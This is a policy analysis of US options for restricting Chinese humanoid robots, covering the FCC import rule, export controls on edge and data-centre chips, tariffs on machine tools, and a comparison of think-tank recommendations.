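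In 2025 researchers at the Spanish company Alias Robotics reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. Other researchers found a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take control of several Unitree models, and one infected robot could infect others nearby. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government used either weakness.

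Alden, in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that storing the data in the United States wouldn't be enough, because the manufacturer could still disable a robot, withhold updates or send it new commands. He is right, and the argument applies to every connected robot whose maker a hostile government could compel. It applies less to a South Korean robot, which the FCC rule treats the same as a Chinese one.

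### Restricting edge chips for robots

Washington could extend its export controls to chips such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor. Companies such as Galbot and UBTech would then have to rework the software they built around that module. The controls would hurt Chinese developers most if imposed just as their humanoids were starting to do useful work.

But China can make substitutes for edge chips more easily than for data-centre chips. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's AI processors, but Jetson Thor instead uses a type of memory found in laptops and phones, which Chinese companies already make. The quantities are also small. China expects to build just over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If each needed one processor, the total would be about a ninth of the number of 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. One obstacle is manufacturing, because TSMC in Taiwan makes several of the Chinese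 driving processors that could replace Jetson. A control that covered TSMC's production of these processors would do more damage than one aimed only at Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia could also design around a lower limit, as it did under past controls with the H800. If Washington lowered the TPP limit to 4,000, Nvidia could sell a slightly slower Jetson Thor. A limit low enough to cover the older Jetson Orin, which has a TPP of about 1,100, would also cover many gaming cards. A licence requirement for any chip going into a robot would avoid this, but officials would have to trace modules about 10 centimetres wide through many distributors.

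The bigger risk to Nvidia is that it could lose its place as the standard platform for developers building robots. Lost sales matter less, because even if all 100,000 humanoids carried a module at the launch price of 25,000 yuan, the total would be about $370 million, less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Nvidia's experience with the H20, a data-centre chip made for China, suggests that position would be hard to win back. Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but by then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

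An export control on edge chips would probably force the makers of China's most advanced humanoids to carry out one difficult redesign. It would barely affect robots like the G1, which can already do without American parts. The United States would also lose most of its influence over the software that Chinese robot developers use.

### Keeping data-centre chips scarce

The existing controls have had a large effect on the supply of computing power. Hudson calls them largely successful, citing 87 AI data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft against 39 run by Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei. These counts are weak evidence, because one site can have more than ten times the capacity of another. Epoch AI provides better evidence, estimating that four years after the first controls, Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The controls on memory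 and chipmaking equipment probably explain much of this gap, though Huawei would have been behind even without them.

Less computing power hasn't kept China from building good world models. Nvidia reported that it trained the first Cosmos models on 10,000 H100 chips over about three months. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could in principle do the same work in 11 days. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed when thousands work together, but the site could still train such a model many times a year. Chip controls also don't apply to published models, so Chinese companies can download Cosmos 3 and π0.5 and adapt them with far less computing power than the original developers used.

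DeepSeek's success with the H800 only partly supports this view. It shows that skilled engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware. But they used chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the gap in the 2022 rule, so V3 is weak evidence of what Chinese developers can do under a control without that gap.

Chip scarcity would matter more if language models stayed at the top of the robot rankings. Unlike a small control model that runs on the robot, they need a data centre's computing power each time the robot acts, as well as during training. Playground's figures for hard tasks work out to $230 of computing per hour of robot work. Under its faster forecast, each task would cost much less but also take much less time, so an hour's work would still cost $240. At that rate, 10,000 robots working at once would use about $2.4 million of computing an hour, and China would need its scarce chips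 for many other things.

The case for the controls is therefore stronger for language models than for world models, and stronger for large fleets than for research. It also depends on Washington keeping to its policy. If US officials approved many licences for the H200, the shortage would ease even if Huawei made no progress, and it would do less to hold back Chinese robots.

### Keeping out Chinese robots

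Alden defends the FCC rule as industrial policy as well as security policy. American researchers overwhelmingly use Unitree's robots, which he describes as the only humanoids on sale with an open platform for developers. He argues that no American company can sensibly invest in a low-cost rival while competing with subsidised production and Shenzhen's dense network of suppliers, but that a protected market would make an "American Unitree" worth building. He adds that acting now would be much cheaper than replacing millions of robots later.

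His point about timing is persuasive. Few American employers have a good use for a humanoid yet, so the rule costs them little today, but it will cost them more if the robots become useful. Even at half human speed, the cheapest Chinese industrial humanoids could pay for themselves in an American factory in under two years, not counting shipping, tariffs and supervision. A robot with $131,000 of non-Chinese parts would take more than five years. Larger orders should narrow the gap, but until then American factories would have less reason to automate than their foreign competitors.

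The rule will have little effect on China's industry as a whole. Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li says in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) that it removes an important future market and shields American developers from price competition, but "will not materially slow" Chinese humanoid development because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets. About three-quarters of humanoids already go to customers in China. *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree still warned investors about the rule. Chinese analysts whom Ma interviewed for the state-run Global Times said the rule could slow American research.

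A company or laboratory can currently import up to 4,000 unauthorised robots of each model for testing and development, according to Alden. About that many humanoids went to factories and warehouses worldwide in the first half of 2026. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40. Alden supports the cut because it would push the industry to build a rival to Unitree. No such rival exists yet, so the cut could also leave large laboratories short of robots for several years.

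American chip controls unintentionally tested what a protected market can do. They kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which left Huawei with customers who had no better choice. Huawei sold more than a million AI processors and improved them, but it remained far behind because it lacked the memory chips and chipmaking machines to produce more. American robot makers would face a similar problem. They can get protection quickly, but few American companies supply precision gears, screws and motors.

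Tariffs could make that shortage worse. Sun reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion in machine tools it used in 2025. She found no American company confirmed to make precision grinders or small-gear grinding machines in volume. A supplier would need both to make reducers and screws. The Commerce Department's investigation covered industrial machinery as well as robots. A tariff on both would protect a new American actuator factory's market but raise the price of its equipment.

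The Department of War could use its exemptions to avoid much of the damage. Alden suggests approving robots assembled in the United States with components from secure allied suppliers if the maker has a credible plan to switch to American ones. This would keep out machines that Beijing could control while letting American companies use Japanese reducers and German screws. A rule limited to Chinese-controlled robots would have done much the same with less paperwork, but it would have given American factories less protection from allied competitors.

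Neither version would apply in other countries. Hudson warns that governments may want both American AI and Chinese robots, and notes that companies in the United Arab Emirates have shown interest in the spherical police robot. An American model could then run on a Chinese machine where US officials can't check who receives its data.

### What the analysts recommend

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was early to propose limits on humanoid imports. Its 2024 annual report advised Congress to consider restricting Chinese-controlled humanoids with advanced dexterity, movement and intelligence, along with energy equipment that a foreign company could service or monitor remotely. In July 2026 the FCC acted on robots and power inverters, a similar pair of products, but its definition of a robot is far broader and includes ordinary robot vacuums. Hardly any humanoid on sale would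 meet a strict reading of the 2024 report's description. That report also called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach general AI.

Hudson makes the same comparison. It favours limits on China's access to chips and wants to stop China from dominating the robot supply chain. Later events and data have weakened some of its evidence. In 2025 it assumed that China couldn't cut off dysprosium without seriously harming itself, but China had already begun to license dysprosium exports, and its broader rules that October helped it win concessions from Washington. Hudson also cites figures showing that Chinese factories use more robots per worker than American ones, whereas the IFR's newer calculation puts China behind.

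In their CSET study, Hannas and colleagues ask for much less. They recommend that the United States and its allies monitor Chinese AI more closely, benchmark its claims, and consider routes to general AI other than larger language models. The RAND study of 1,181 companies describes China's physical AI companies as a hedge that American industry lacks, which suggests that the United States should also support a wider range of research at home. Kyle Chan reads Chinese policy as aiming mainly to raise productivity with AI. If he is right, the best American response is to get useful AI into factories and offices faster, and restrictions on China become less important.

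The table shows what would happen to each position if China led only in output, meaning it built more robots and published more papers but did not have better models or get more useful work from its machines.

| Source | Advice, or what follows from its findings | Depends on | If China led only in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Limit imports of Chinese humanoids | Remote control and data risks | Stands |
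| Commission | A huge programme for general AI | A close race in capability | Robots would no longer support it |
| Hudson | Prevent Chinese dominance of the supply chain | China's manufacturing | Stands |
| Hudson | Restrict China's access to chips | The link between computing and capability | Stands, as a way to keep an American lead |
| CSET | Monitor China and benchmark its claims | Uncertainty about capability | Stands |
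| CSET | Look beyond larger language models | Embodiment as a route to general AI | Much weaker |
| RAND | Support a wider range of research | Uncertainty about which methods will win | Stands, but less urgent |
| Kyle Chan | Speed up adoption at home | China's focus on productivity | Less urgent |

The advice about general AI would be weakened most, because even a million humanoids that can dance would not be evidence that embodiment leads to general AI. The case for import limits would still hold, because a badly made robot with a camera and a network connection may be easier to hijack than a good one. The military argument would hold in part, since cheap machines in large numbers can matter in war, but Hudson's claims about humanoids that replace soldiers require much better models than anyone has shown.

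CSET's proposal to benchmark Chinese systems would cost the least of these policies, and the results would help policymakers judge how useful the others would be. American testers could measure the robots' speed, errors and need for human help on ordinary factory jobs, as China's June campaign requires at its own sites. The FCC's rule still allows testers to import the robots.
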